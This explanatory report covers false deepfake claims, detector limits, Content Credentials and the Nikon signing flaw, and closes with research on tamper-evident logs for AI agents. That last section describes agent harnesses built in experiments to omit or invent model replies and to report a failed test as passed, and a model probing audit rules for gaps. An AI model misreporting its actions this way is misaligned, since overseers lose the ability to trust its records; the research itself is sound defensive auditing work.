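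That answer was weak evidence. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors and chatbots on political videos from social media. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 74% of them correctly, but about 82% of the videos were fake, so a program that called every video fake would have done better. Low resolution and compression can also explain the cartoonish look, because they remove fine detail. *Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026) found that distortions in a video can make viewers trust it less.

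Reuters checked the clip with a manipulation-detection tool and found no evidence of tampering, but said it would continue its review, according to Atlas News' *X006-VENEZUELA ATAQUE LANCHA ESTADOS UNIDOS* (2025). How strongly such a result suggests that a video is real depends on how many fakes the tool misses. If, hypothetically, the tool clears 90% of real videos and 50% of fakes, a clean result is only 1.8 times as likely for a real video as for a fake. That would raise a 50% chance that the video is real to about 64%.

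Journalists also had less evidence to check than in Minab, where Bellingcat authenticated a missile video by matching its buildings to a real place. The boat video was filmed over open sea, with no buildings to match, and journalists did not have the original file. Daren Dhoray, a cybersecurity expert, told the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian that someone might have run a real video through an AI tool, which would lead a detector to flag it as AI. A person might do this just to sharpen a blurred picture, so even a correct finding that AI had altered the clip would not have shown that the strike was invented.

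The better evidence came from outside the clip. The same newspaper reported that relatives and friends had identified Venezuelan men among the dead. Venezuela's position also changed. On 3 September the interior minister, Diosdado Cabello, said that Washington had "invented" the attack, according to Ara's *Venezuela says the United States "invented" the attack on a ship* (2025). Eight days later he accused the Americans of having "openly confessed to killing 11 people" and denied that any of the dead belonged to the gang, according to Baird Maritime's *Venezuelan minister alleges*. The AI claim had become a handicap because Venezuela could not condemn the killings while denying that they had happened.

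### What the real clip left out

The first strike killed nine of the 11 people on the boat, according to Democracy Now!'s *Went to Sea and Never Came Back* (2026). The other two held on to the wreckage for 45 minutes and reportedly signalled for help, until a second strike killed them. Trump described a single strike that killed all 11, and the video he posted showed only the first attack.

The White House confirmed the second strike in December 2025. In its annual defence law, Congress withheld part of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel budget until he gave its committees the unedited strike videos. Hegseth refused to release the full recording to the public, and the video of the second strike was still unreleased in September 2026.

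These disclosures make it even less plausible that the strike was invented, since American officials had no reason to admit killing the survivors of an attack that never happened. They also show that a finding of "no manipulation" may mean only that every frame in a clip is genuine, even if someone has left out the most important part. The full recording could show what the survivors were doing and how long they were in the water, though it might not reveal who they were.

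| Question | Evidence in September 2025 | What came out later |
|---|---|---|
| Did AI generate the clip? | A chatbot's answer for, Reuters' preliminary check against | The confirmed second strike makes an invented attack very implausible |
| How did the 11 people die? | Trump described one strike | Nine died in the first strike and two in the second |
| Who were they? | Trump called them gang members; Venezuela denied it | The United States has not publicly named them |
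| Was the boat carrying drugs? | Trump's statement | The public has seen no proof |

Democracy Now! reported that the campaign had killed at least 227 people in nearly 70 strikes by September 2026. Turse (2026) reports in *Total Whitewash* that the Pentagon claimed in August to have killed no civilians in the boat strikes, and that government officials called the Pentagon's report a "joke". A deepfake detector cannot help with that dispute because it is about who the victims were.

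### The mother accused of making deepfakes

The United States lost little from Ñáñez's claim, but a private person accused of making a deepfake can lose much more. In March 2021, prosecutors in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, said that Raffaela Spone had anonymously sent her daughter's cheerleading coaches fake pictures of other girls naked, drinking or smoking, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Bucks County woman created ‘deepfake’ videos to harass rivals* (2021). District Attorney Matt Weintraub told journalists that the police had reviewed the images and concluded they were deepfakes.

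Two months later Weintraub's office dropped the claim. He now said that the police were "unable to confirm the video evidence was falsified", according to a press report that Nemann Law Offices reposted. A judge still sent Spone to trial on three counts of cyber harassment of a child and one of harassment, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported. Prosecutors now argued that the messages themselves were meant to smear and threaten the girls, whether or not the pictures were fake.

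Spone went on trial in March 2022, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bucks cheerleading mom goes on trial for allegedly harassing her daughter’s rivals* (2022). The court convicted her of harassment and sentenced her to three years' probation, and she appealed. Gizmodo later reported that the pictures and videos she had sent were real, and that Weintraub never presented the further evidence of deepfakes he had threatened to.

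Spone filed a defamation suit against Weintraub, one of the families and the officers who had arrested her. She alleges that officials knew a video of a girl vaping was authentic but kept calling it a deepfake. Gizmodo obtained sworn statements from a cheerleader and a parent that appeared to support her. Her claim that officials knew is much more serious than a claim that they were mistaken, and it needs separate proof.

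The conviction does not make the original accusation true. Prosecutors had said publicly that Spone fabricated sexual images of teenagers, and the correction came after the story had spread internationally. In Inside Edition's *Cheerleader Says Damage Already Done*, her 17-year-old daughter and her lawyer described the lasting harm. The programme also reported that the charges had been dropped, although the harassment counts were still pending, so it may have misled some viewers. Before announcing a deepfake, the police could have looked for the original recording and asked the people in it when and where it was filmed.

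### The graves in Minab and a blanket in Gaza

After the strike on the school in Minab, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. Some accounts belonging to the Iranian opposition abroad immediately called it AI-generated. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) reports that later checks confirmed it was authentic. Chatbots added to the confusion by attributing a real photograph of the graves to another disaster.

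The opposition accounts may have believed what they wrote. Iran's government has lied for decades and often dismisses evidence of its own violence as foreign fabrication, so its opponents had good reason to distrust a picture from one of its ministers. But a government that often lies can still post a real photograph. The distrust was also dangerous. Alimardani and Rigot write that during the attacks of June 2025, some Iranians assumed the government was exaggerating the death toll until they saw the consequences themselves.

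They also describe Saeed Ismail, a displaced young man from northern Gaza who was raising money online for food. Users of the social network Bluesky accused him of being an AI creation because the English embroidered on his blanket was garbled, and he spent hours proving that he was real. Image generators often garble text, but so do manufacturers who use English as decoration.

### The liar's dividend

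The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" in 2019 for the benefit liars get from being able to dismiss genuine recordings as fake. Someone caught on camera can do this plausibly only if the public knows that convincing fakes exist.

Dashti (2026), in *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, considers how a defendant at the International Criminal Court could dismiss a real recording as fake. A commander recorded giving an unlawful order might say that someone had cloned his voice. Even if the judges do not believe him, he may delay the trial or force the other side to pay for experts. Answering his one-sentence claim may require the original file, the phone that recorded it, the platform's records and a laboratory.

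Dashti proposes three steps. First, the party relying on a recording gives basic evidence of where it came from. Anyone who objects must then name a concrete reason to doubt that recording, beyond the fact that AI can make fakes. Finally, the judges order as much checking as the reason and the importance of the evidence justify. The Rome Statute forbids shifting the burden of proof to the accused, but Dashti argues that having to give a reason for a closer look is different from having to prove a forgery.

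That distinction seems sound, but chatbots have made it easy to produce concrete-sounding reasons for calling a video fake. Ñáñez had a list of them, and could have got a similar one for almost any blurred video. Judges would have to test whether a reason distinguishes fakes from genuine recordings, since a strange-looking explosion may appear in both.

### Does the lie pay?

The political scientists Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested the liar's dividend in five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Most participants read about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians had made offensive or embarrassing remarks, while the other 3,467 watched a video of the remarks. In four of the experiments, some participants then read an invented statement from the politician calling the story false or the video a deepfake, and others saw no response.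 One version of the statement stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and the other blamed political opponents.

The researchers combined four questions about support for the politician into one score. For written scandals, false claims based on uncertainty raised support by an average of 0.17 standard deviations, and those based on blaming opponents raised it by 0.21. An increase of 0.2 would move a typical participant from the 50th to about the 58th percentile. In the first experiment, 44% of participants opposed the politician after reading about a scandal and seeing no response, compared with 32–34% of those who also read a false claim.

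The lie produced no significant gain against video in three of four comparisons. The exception was an increase of 0.14 standard deviations in November 2022, when the politician blamed opponents. American elections had just taken place, which may have made people more partisan. More people also knew about deepfakes by then, as the share who had never heard of them had fallen from 22% to 8%. In a summary for Brookings, the researchers suggested that false deepfake claims might become more effective as awareness grows.

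It is less clear that the politicians benefited from the existence of fakes in particular. In the remaining experiment, a claim of misinformation earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than an apology, but not significantly more than a plain denial, which politicians used long before deepfakes. The claims also had mixed effects on whether people believed the scandal, so some participants may have just liked a politician who fought back. In one experiment, a fact-check removed the gain in support.

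A newer experiment did find a liar's dividend for video. In early 2024, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026, *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*) showed 182 people a real clip of one of two American politicians slurring their words, and told them to imagine that it was circulating with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either the politician's apology or the politician's false claim that the video was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 when they lied, and 2.97 and 3.01 when they apologised.

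This is a large difference, but it does not show that lying works better than saying nothing, because the experiment had no group in which the politician stayed silent. An apology for being drunk at work confirms the misconduct and may have lowered the ratings by itself. The lie made people more inclined to think the video was fake, but in the researchers' analysis this accounted for only about 0.2 of the 1.2-point gap. The sample was also small, German and mostly students, who had no stake in the politicians' careers.

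Even people who had read an apology were on average undecided about whether one of the two genuine videos was manipulated. This is more worrying than the main result, because some viewers apparently doubted a video that its subject had just admitted was real.

Neither group of researchers tested people who had seen videos made by the generators of 2026. Better fakes make a false denial more plausible, so the early finding that such denials fail against video is probably out of date. Repeating the American experiments with new participants, including a comparison group that sees no denial, would show how much has changed.

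### Why detectors rarely settle the matter

A deepfake detector is usually a program that has learned from labelled examples to recognise traces of manipulation, and it works best on fakes like those it learned from. *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on clips from platforms such as TikTok and YouTube, where people add captions, stickers and beauty filters. One detector's accuracy fell from 99% on a laboratory collection to 69% on these clips. Another flagged 27% of real images as fake, and 39% after heavy skin smoothing.

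New generators cause a separate problem for detectors. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested nine detectors on 271 real videos and 2,420 fake videos of people speaking, which they made with seven recent generators. Each detector's score was how often it would rate a random fake as more suspicious than a random real video, so guessing earns 50%. All nine were trained on an older collection of manipulated faces, so detectors with newer training might do better. Yang and colleagues improved results on social media clips by retraining, but developers would have to keep retraining as generators change.

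| Test | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Political videos from social media | Three commercial tools were right 77%, 75% and 45% of the time; calling everything fake would score about 82% |
| Yang and colleagues | Clips from five social platforms | One detector was right 69% of the time |
| Shykula and colleagues | Five-second clips of people speaking | Nine detectors scored between 44% and 70%, where 50% is chance |

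People were not much better. Participants in the study by Shykula and colleagues recognised 52.6% of the fakes and 76.0% of the real clips. They called the other 24% of real clips fake, so they were only about 2.2 times as likely to call a fake clip fake as to call a real clip fake. The clips had no sound or context, which people can often use to judge a video.

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose that it judges 90% of fakes and 90% of real clips correctly. This is generous: *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a test on fakes that circulated in 2024, in which no commercial system reached 90% accuracy. A news agency runs the detector on 1,000 clips, of which 10 are fake:

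- It flags 9 of the 10 fakes.
- It also flags 99 of the 990 real clips.
- Of the 108 flagged clips, 9 are fake, or about 8%.

A flag from the detector makes the agency about eight times as confident that a clip is fake, but 11 out of 12 flagged clips are still real. An agency that published every flag as a finding would accuse many honest people.

A clip that two governments are arguing about is not a random one, so the starting odds that it is fake may be much higher than 1 in 100. But the parties usually disagree about those odds. With this detector, a flag should raise a 10% suspicion to 50% and an 80% suspicion to 97%, so two people can reason correctly from the same result and still disagree. Running several detectors helps less than one might expect, because programs trained on similar examples tend to make the same mistakes. Using several also lets each side choose the result it prefers.

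Dashti therefore treats a detector's output as one piece of context for judges to weigh along with the recording's history and independent evidence. A cryptographic hash can show that nobody changed a file after an investigator collected it, but a file that was fake from the start also has a valid hash. Investigators also need to know how the file was created, which signed media records are meant to show.

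## Content Credentials as proof of where a recording came from

Content Credentials are signed records that a camera or program attaches to a file when creating or editing it, so that others can check where the file came from. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, sets the standard, which Google, OpenAI and TikTok use. Signing doesn't require autonomy, since the camera follows fixed rules once its owner turns the function on.

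### How a digital signature works

A device that signs files has a pair of linked keys, which are very large numbers. It signs with the private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but not to make one.

A toy version of RSA, one of the signature methods the standard allows, shows how this works. In this example, the public key is the numbers 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the photograph's cryptographic hash is 4. "Mod 33" means the remainder after dividing by 33.

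signature = 4⁷ mod 33 = 16

check = 16³ mod 33 = 4

The check gives the photograph's hash, so whoever made the signature had the private key. If someone alters the picture and its hash becomes 5, the check still gives 4, and the mismatch reveals the change. To work out the private key, a forger would have to find the two prime numbers that multiply to 33. That is easy for 33, but real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, which no publicly known method can factor in a reasonable time on existing computers.

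The signature doesn't show who holds the signing key. To show that, the signer needs a certificate, in which a company called a certificate authority confirms the holder's identity. C2PA keeps a trust list of the authorities it has approved.

### From the camera to the newspaper

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a collapsed bridge and sends it to a newspaper.

1. The camera computes a hash of the image.
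2. It records the hash, the time, the camera model and other details as "assertions", and lists these in a claim.
3. It signs the claim with its private key. The assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest, which the camera stores in the file.
4. The camera or a later program can send a hash to a time-stamping authority, which returns a signed record of the time. The Content Authenticity Initiative, which publishes free software for the standard, compares this authority to a notary.
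5. A picture editor at the newspaper crops and brightens the photograph, so the camera's hash no longer matches it. The editing program keeps the camera's manifest and adds a second one, with a new hash and a list of the edits, which it signs with its own key.
6. The newspaper adds a manifest that names it as the publisher, and signs that too.
7. A reader's checking tool hashes the published file, compares the result with the newest manifest, checks the signatures and traces the certificates to the trust list. For the newspaper's signature, it can also use a list of verified news publishers from IPTC, a standards body for the news industry.

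The reader has only the cropped picture and can't recompute the camera's original hash from it. The reader therefore has to trust the editing program's link between the two versions, and the program could in principle attach the camera's manifest to a different picture. If anyone disputes the photograph, the newspaper can produce the original file to show that the cropped picture came from it.

### What a valid credential proves

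A valid credential proves that someone with access to a particular key signed a set of claims about a file, and that neither has changed since. It doesn't prove that the claims are true. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, bases trust on the signer's identity, so a reader still has to decide whether the signer is honest and competent.

A photographer can stage a scene, set the camera's clock wrong or write a false caption, and the signature will still be valid. A camera can also sign a photograph of a screen. According to Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, its technology can verify that the subject was three-dimensional, which would detect a photographed screen but not a staged scene. A signed clip of the Venezuelan boat strike could still have left out the second attack.

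| Result of the check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Valid signature from a camera | That camera's key signed this file | Whether the scene was staged |
| Valid signature from an AI generator | The generator's key signed this file | Whether anyone meant to deceive |
| Hash does not match | The file changed after signing | Whether someone falsified it or a website merely resized it |
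| Revoked certificate | The signature is no longer good evidence | Whether the picture is genuine |
| No credential | Almost nothing | Where the file came from |

The last row depends on how many people use credentials. Suppose that 2% of genuine news pictures carry one, and no fakes do. A missing credential is almost as common among genuine pictures (98%) as among fakes (100%), so it multiplies the odds that a picture is fake by only 1.02. If 90% of genuine pictures had credentials, a missing credential would multiply those odds by 10. Widespread use would make the scheme more informative, but it would also cast suspicion on people who can't afford a suitable camera or don't dare to sign their work.

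### Finding a lost credential

Credentials are easy to lose. A screenshot creates a new file without the manifest, and many websites discard the manifest when they compress a picture. Publishers can prepare for this by keeping a copy of the manifest online and linking the picture to it with a watermark or a fingerprint. A watermark is a faint pattern in the pixels that can carry an identifying number. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the picture's appearance, and it changes little when someone resizes or compresses the picture. A checking tool reads the watermark or calculates the fingerprint, then uses it to look up the manifest.

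These methods are useful because they tolerate changes to a file, but this also makes them weaker than a hash. If someone erases one body from a photograph of a massacre, the fingerprint may still match and the tool may return the original's genuine credential, so the reader has to compare the two pictures.

AI companies also watermark their models' output, and errors in reading these watermarks can lead to false accusations. In October 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google updated the tool after the investigation. These denials don't prove that the labels were wrong, but a politician whose photograph lacked signed Content Credentials would have had little other evidence to offer.

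### The Nikon failure

Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025. Eight days later it confirmed a flaw that the photographer Adam Horshack had discovered. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) explained that the camera could combine several images into one and sign the result, even if one of them came from a camera without credentials.

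Horshack first used this to get a signature for a photograph of a screenshot. Within weeks, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), he got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. Nobody had stolen a key or broken the cryptography, so the signature was genuine even though the record it signed was false.

Nikon suspended the service, which stopped new users from getting certificates. Cameras that already had one could keep signing images until their owners next connected them to Nikon's cloud. About two weeks after confirming the flaw, Nikon emailed registered users to say it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice* reproduces the email, in which Nikon said the credentials on users' existing images "cannot be used as proof of provenance".

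Even after the revocation, the usual checking tools continued to accept the forgeries because they did not look up whether a certificate had been revoked. When Horshack turned the lookup on, the tools correctly rejected his images. He asked the developers of one popular tool to turn the lookup on by default.

Time-stamps help explain why a tool might not look up whether a certificate has been revoked. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative, a time-stamp shows that a device signed a file while its certificate was still valid, so a tool doesn't have to check the certificate's status years later. This works well if the certificate has expired or a thief stole the key on a known date, but not if a flaw was present from the start, because the forgeries were also signed while the certificate was valid. C2PA's security guidance allows revoking only the signatures from a particular period,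 which could cover this case, but the tool would still have to look up the revocation.

The remedy also harmed honest photographers. If someone photographed a real crime with a Z6III on 1 September 2025, the picture's credential is now as worthless as the one on the pug image. The photographer would have to show that the picture is authentic using the original file, other pictures from the scene and witnesses.

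Nikon withdrew its certificates fairly quickly but has been much slower to restore the service. The service was still disabled on 25 August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026). The changes listed in October in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) don't include a repair to the service.

Google had the same problem as Nikon. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) includes an AI-generated image with valid credentials from Google's Pixel camera app, which has the highest security rating that C2PA currently defines.

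### Signing at the sensor

Apple introduced a different design in September 2026 with the iPhone 18 Pro. In its optional Reference Image mode, the camera sensor signs the raw data before any other part of the phone can alter them. *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (Gregory, 2026) compares the signed data to a film negative. If the owner later wants to use the picture as proof, Apple's servers check the signature, convert the data into a viewable image with as little processing as possible, and sign that image with Apple's own key.

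This should prevent a forgery like the pug, which entered the Nikon as a stored file instead of through the lens. Apple can also revoke every image from a sensor if its pictures no longer match what such a sensor would physically produce. Gregory, who helped write C2PA's guiding principles and received a briefing from Apple, considers it the most reliable method of capture so far. But Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether its fraud checks can recognise a photograph of a screen. Developers quoted in InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) raised the same objection and pointed out that the promise of anonymity depends on Apple's cloud.

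A court or newspaper that relies on such an image also has to trust Apple, which makes the sensor, holds the final key and does not disclose how its fraud checks work.

### Photographers in danger

A record that proves where a picture came from can also lead the police to the person who took it. Masnick (2026) retells a scenario from WITNESS, a human rights group that helps people film abuses. A documentary maker's distributors require her to use editing software with Content Credentials, and she enters her name, email address and country when she installs it. She films evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to send it to journalists anonymously. If the software has put her details in the file, she may reveal her identity without knowing it.

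The World Privacy Forum, a research group, notes that C2PA's rules let users remove some sensitive data and call for people to have a choice about using credentials, but a company that builds the standard into its product can override both protections. Leaving out a photographer's name may not keep them anonymous, either. If a camera signs everything with the same certificate, one signed holiday picture on the photographer's public account could identify them as the source of an anonymous picture.

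Apple's design avoids that risk by putting the same Apple signature on every Reference Image, and it doesn't use location for verification. But a Reference Image shows everything the sensor captured, including whatever the owner has since edited out. A photographer who blurs a witness's face in the ordinary version can't safely publish the Reference Image to prove that the rest is authentic. It may then be better to show the original privately to a court or a trusted newspaper.

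### An app made for courts

The International Bar Association, a worldwide lawyers' organisation, launched a phone app called eyeWitness to Atrocities in 2015. The app records the location, date, time and device along with each photograph, video or sound recording, and encrypts the material on the phone. According to the association's *Technology meets justice*, nobody can alter a recording once the user has uploaded it to storage run by its partner LexisNexis.

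eyeWitness differs from Content Credentials mainly in that an organisation keeps the original recording. A file signed with Content Credentials can pass through hundreds of accounts without anyone taking responsibility for it. With eyeWitness, a court can ask the people who run the storage how they received the recording and who has had access to it since. This gives the recording a chain of custody from the upload onwards, but only if the person filming had already installed the app.

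In July 2017 a lawyer on a fact-finding mission in the Democratic Republic of Congo filmed mass graves in villages that a militia had attacked. Two commanders, known as Castro and Kizito, later stood trial. WITNESS's *Use of Video Evidence leads to Justice in Democratic Republic of Congo* says the material had to pass a rigorous check for tampering and the trial included an extract from the video. The court convicted both men of crimes against humanity in September 2018. According to *Mass atrocities?*, this was the first time a court had admitted evidence recorded with the app.

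According to the same article, the full written judgment was not available, so nobody could tell how much the footage had contributed. Authentic footage of a grave can show where it is and what it looked like when it was filmed, but prosecutors need other evidence to prove who killed the people buried there.

Lawyers who worked on the case warn in Just Security that many similar apps record inaccurate or inconsistent data, which may make footage harder to use in court. Either side may also ask for documents about the software, so an app may not help the people who took risks to use it if its makers can't explain how it works.

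By May 2025, eyeWitness footage had supported four cases in Ukraine, according to the International Bar Association's *Ukrainian court cases rely on footage* (2025). The association calls the footage "tamper-proof", which is too strong a description of everything the app records. Both armies in Ukraine interfere with satellite navigation, so the app may record the wrong location, and secure storage can't correct that. A court should still compare the recorded location with what the video shows.

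### When there is no credential

Most recordings of war reach investigators through social media, have no credentials, and were not made with a special app. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, which the UN Human Rights Office and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, first published in 2020, explains how to handle them. It is guidance, so no court has to admit evidence just because an investigator followed it.

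When an anonymous account posts a video of a drone hitting a market, an investigator first saves the file, the web address, the page's code and the surrounding comments, and notes who collected them and when. The investigator computes a hash, stores one copy untouched and works on another. If the account later disappears, a court can still see what it posted.

The investigator then verifies the source, the file and the content. This includes checking whether the account normally posts from that town and whether an older copy of the video exists elsewhere. Metadata may show the recording device or traces of editing. The buildings should match satellite pictures, the shadows should fit the claimed time of day, and other people's recordings should show the same explosion from different angles.

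These checks take skilled people hours or days, whereas software can check a signature in seconds. Investigators still need them for important signed footage, because they test whether the event happened as described, which a signature can't do. Under the protocol, investigators should also consider the safety of the people who filmed or appear in a recording before publishing anything that could identify them.

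### Adoption and labelling law at the end of 2026

News organisations can now buy a complete system, but only for certain cameras. In May, Canon began offering one in Europe, the Middle East and Africa for two models, the EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II (Canon, 2026). Stout reports in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* that Sony has since opened its service to individual photographers. In December 2026 that service still covered only photographs, although many of the recordings that governments dispute are videos.

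Ordinary readers are also beginning to see credentials. By September, Google Messages had started displaying them on Android phones. Sood (2026), in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*, correctly warned that they show a file's attached history, not whether the file is real.

The new laws mostly concern media made by AI. The EU's AI Act requires clear labels on deepfakes from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The same part of the act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output so that software can recognise it. The code of practice is voluntary and describes ways to comply.

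California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day. It requires large AI providers to mark generated media and offer a tool for checking the marks. TechInformed reports that the penalty is $5,000 per violation and that each day counts as a separate violation. The legislature was then considering Senate Bill 1000, which would extend the act to smaller providers.

These duties will help with careless or commercial use of AI, but a propagandist who runs an open model on a private computer can ignore them. Viewers may also start to assume that a video without an AI label is genuine, which would help the propagandist.

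California's later requirements are more relevant to proving that footage is real. From 1 January 2027, Assembly Bill 853, which the legislature passed in 2025, requires large online platforms to detect standard provenance data in the content they distribute. Duties for makers of cameras and other recording devices begin on 1 January 2028 and cover only new products, so the phones and cameras people already own will keep producing unsigned pictures for years.

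## Tamper-evident logs of what an AI system did

Content Credentials record where a picture came from. A log can similarly record the commands an AI agent ran, the emails it sent and who approved them. But the company that built or ran the agent usually keeps the log, and that company may itself be accused of causing the harm. Tesla had the crash file that the plaintiffs in Florida needed, and Amazon has not published the commands that its Kiro agent ran before the 2025 outage.

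*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for investigating groups of AI agents and sums up the problem as "the record is produced by the suspects". A tamper-evident log partly solves this by letting others detect later changes. The agents in this section are highly autonomous because they choose their own steps towards a goal that a person sets, while the logging software only follows fixed rules.

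### Three entries in a hash chain

Tamper-evident logs usually link each entry to the one before it with a cryptographic hash. Suppose a company's AI agent pays three invoices, for $120, $950 and $80. In a toy version of the method, the logging program multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the payment, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder as the new hash. The first entry has no previous hash, so the program starts from an agreed value, here 1.

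| Entry | Payment | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $120 | (7 × 1 + 120) mod 97 | 30 |
| 2 | $950 | (7 × 30 + 950) mod 97 | 93 |
| 3 | $80 | (7 × 93 + 80) mod 97 | 52 |

Someone at the company later changes the $950 to $450 to hide an overpayment. An auditor who repeats the calculation for entry 2 gets 78 instead of 93 and discovers the change. The forger could replace the 93 with 78, but the program used 93 to calculate the hash of entry 3, so the forger would also have to change that hash from 52 to 44. In a log with thousands of entries, the forger would have to change the hash of every later entry as well.

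The toy version is easy to cheat because a payment of $853 also gives a hash of 93. Real logs often use SHA-256, a hash function with 2²⁵⁶ possible results, and nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same hash.

Even with the chain, whoever controls the log can change an entry and recalculate all the later hashes, and the rewritten log would pass every check. The company can rule this out by giving the latest hash to someone else. If it had sent the number 52 to its bank on the day of the payments, the rewritten log, which ends in 44, would not match. The bank's copy would also show if someone had cut the log short. Without it, entries 1 and 2 could pass for the whole log because, as *BioFirewall* (2026) points out, the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain.

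Publishing a hash protects only the entries that already exist. If the company publishes one every hour, an intruder who takes over its computer at 11:50 can still rewrite everything logged since the 11:00 hash. Publishing more often shortens this period and need not cost much. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested a system that, after every 100 entries, publishes a hash on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain. This cost $2.30 per 100,000 entries, and the logging delayed each action by about 48 millionths of a second. The system detected every entry that the researchers edited, deleted or moved. The researchers consider blockchains useful mainly when the parties to a dispute have not agreed in advance on someone they all trust. Otherwise, a time-stamping authority may be simpler and cheaper.

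A company can publish hashes without revealing what its agent did. In the same system, the company encrypts each entry with a separate key, so it can show an auditor some entries without revealing the rest. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log that erases the sensitive contents of old entries but keeps their hashes, so the chain still passes the check after the company deletes someone's personal data.

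### The event nobody logged

Suppose the agent also paid $700 to a fourth supplier, and the program never logged it. The three hashes would still be 30, 93 and 52, and the last one would still match the bank's copy. A hash chain can show that nobody has altered the log's entries (integrity), but not that every event has an entry (completeness).

Better cryptography can't show whether a log omits something the agent did. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives a short proof. Suppose the agent made three payments in one history and four in another, but the logs are identical. Anyone who has only the log must give the same count in both cases, and that count will be wrong in at least one of them. An auditor also needs a record that someone else wrote, such as a bank statement listing four payments.

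Numbering the entries can reveal some omissions. If the log goes from entry 41 to entry 43, entry 42 is missing. This works if the recorder assigns a number to every action before the action takes effect. An omission leaves no gap if a program writes its own log and numbers only the entries it keeps, or if the action never passes through the recorder.

An agent's "harness" is the program that passes messages between the AI model and its tools, and it usually writes the log as well. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to one harness's log and made the harness write a false record. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain passed the check in all 28 runs, because nobody had changed the entries after the harness wrote them.

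The researchers also found omissions they had not planned. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, rejects any reply that tries to use several tools at once. It then prompts the model to try again, but logs neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, replies were missing from 19 of 28 logs in one set of runs. Although these omissions were not meant to deceive, an investigator reading such a log could wrongly conclude that the model had never attempted a particular command.

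Careful reading does not reliably reveal whether a log has been altered. In one study, researchers altered 115 logs in one place each and gave both versions to AI and human readers. One of the better AI readers flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals as altered. A majority of the human readers flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals.

### Recorders outside the agent's control

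A harness has to exchange messages with the model and act on a computer, so a separate program can record both. Dai and colleagues built such a recorder, which the harness could not change, and compared its record with the harness's log. Anything missing from the log was an omission, and anything that appeared only in the log was an invention or an alteration.

This comparison exposed all 28 false logs. In a stricter test, the researchers set their rules in advance and then ran agents on a model from a different company. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. Another AI model, given the rules, tried to get around them and found one gap, which the researchers closed by changing one line.

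Recording both kinds of traffic proved important. In one experiment, the harness reported to the model that a failed software test had passed. The recorded messages therefore contained the false result, and only the recorder's separate note of how the test program ended showed the failure.

The tests covered five harnesses and tasks of at most seven minutes, so they don't show how well the method works for an agent that runs for weeks. The method also still depends on trusting whoever operates the recorder. Dai and colleagues checked their own recorder against the model provider's copies of 708 exchanges, and every one matched. An investigator could do the same if the provider kept such copies and agreed to release them. None of the 16 agent-building frameworks the researchers examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself.

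An outside record is especially valuable for checking human approvals. Zhao and colleagues describe an invented firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's log shows that a user clicked "confirm" in the chat window for one email, but the firm's policy requires approval through a separate authorisation server, and that server's complete log contains no approval for the email. This one email disproves the firm's claim. The click is weak evidence that a person approved sending that email to that recipient, because the agent's own software recorded it.

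The server's log for another email is missing because the firm lost an hour of data while moving its files. Zhao and colleagues consider this case "undecidable". Someone may have approved the email and the record may have been lost, so an auditor who reported a violation might be making a false accusation. The auditor can still criticise the firm for losing the data. A third email appears in the mail system but not in the agent's signed log. Either the agent or a person using the same account may have sent it, and the log can't show which.

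A firm that claims a person approved every email its agent sent needs evidence about all of those emails to prove it, but one unapproved email is enough to disprove it. Companies should therefore be more cautious about saying that a person always approves an action than about admitting that nobody did.

### What an agent's log needs

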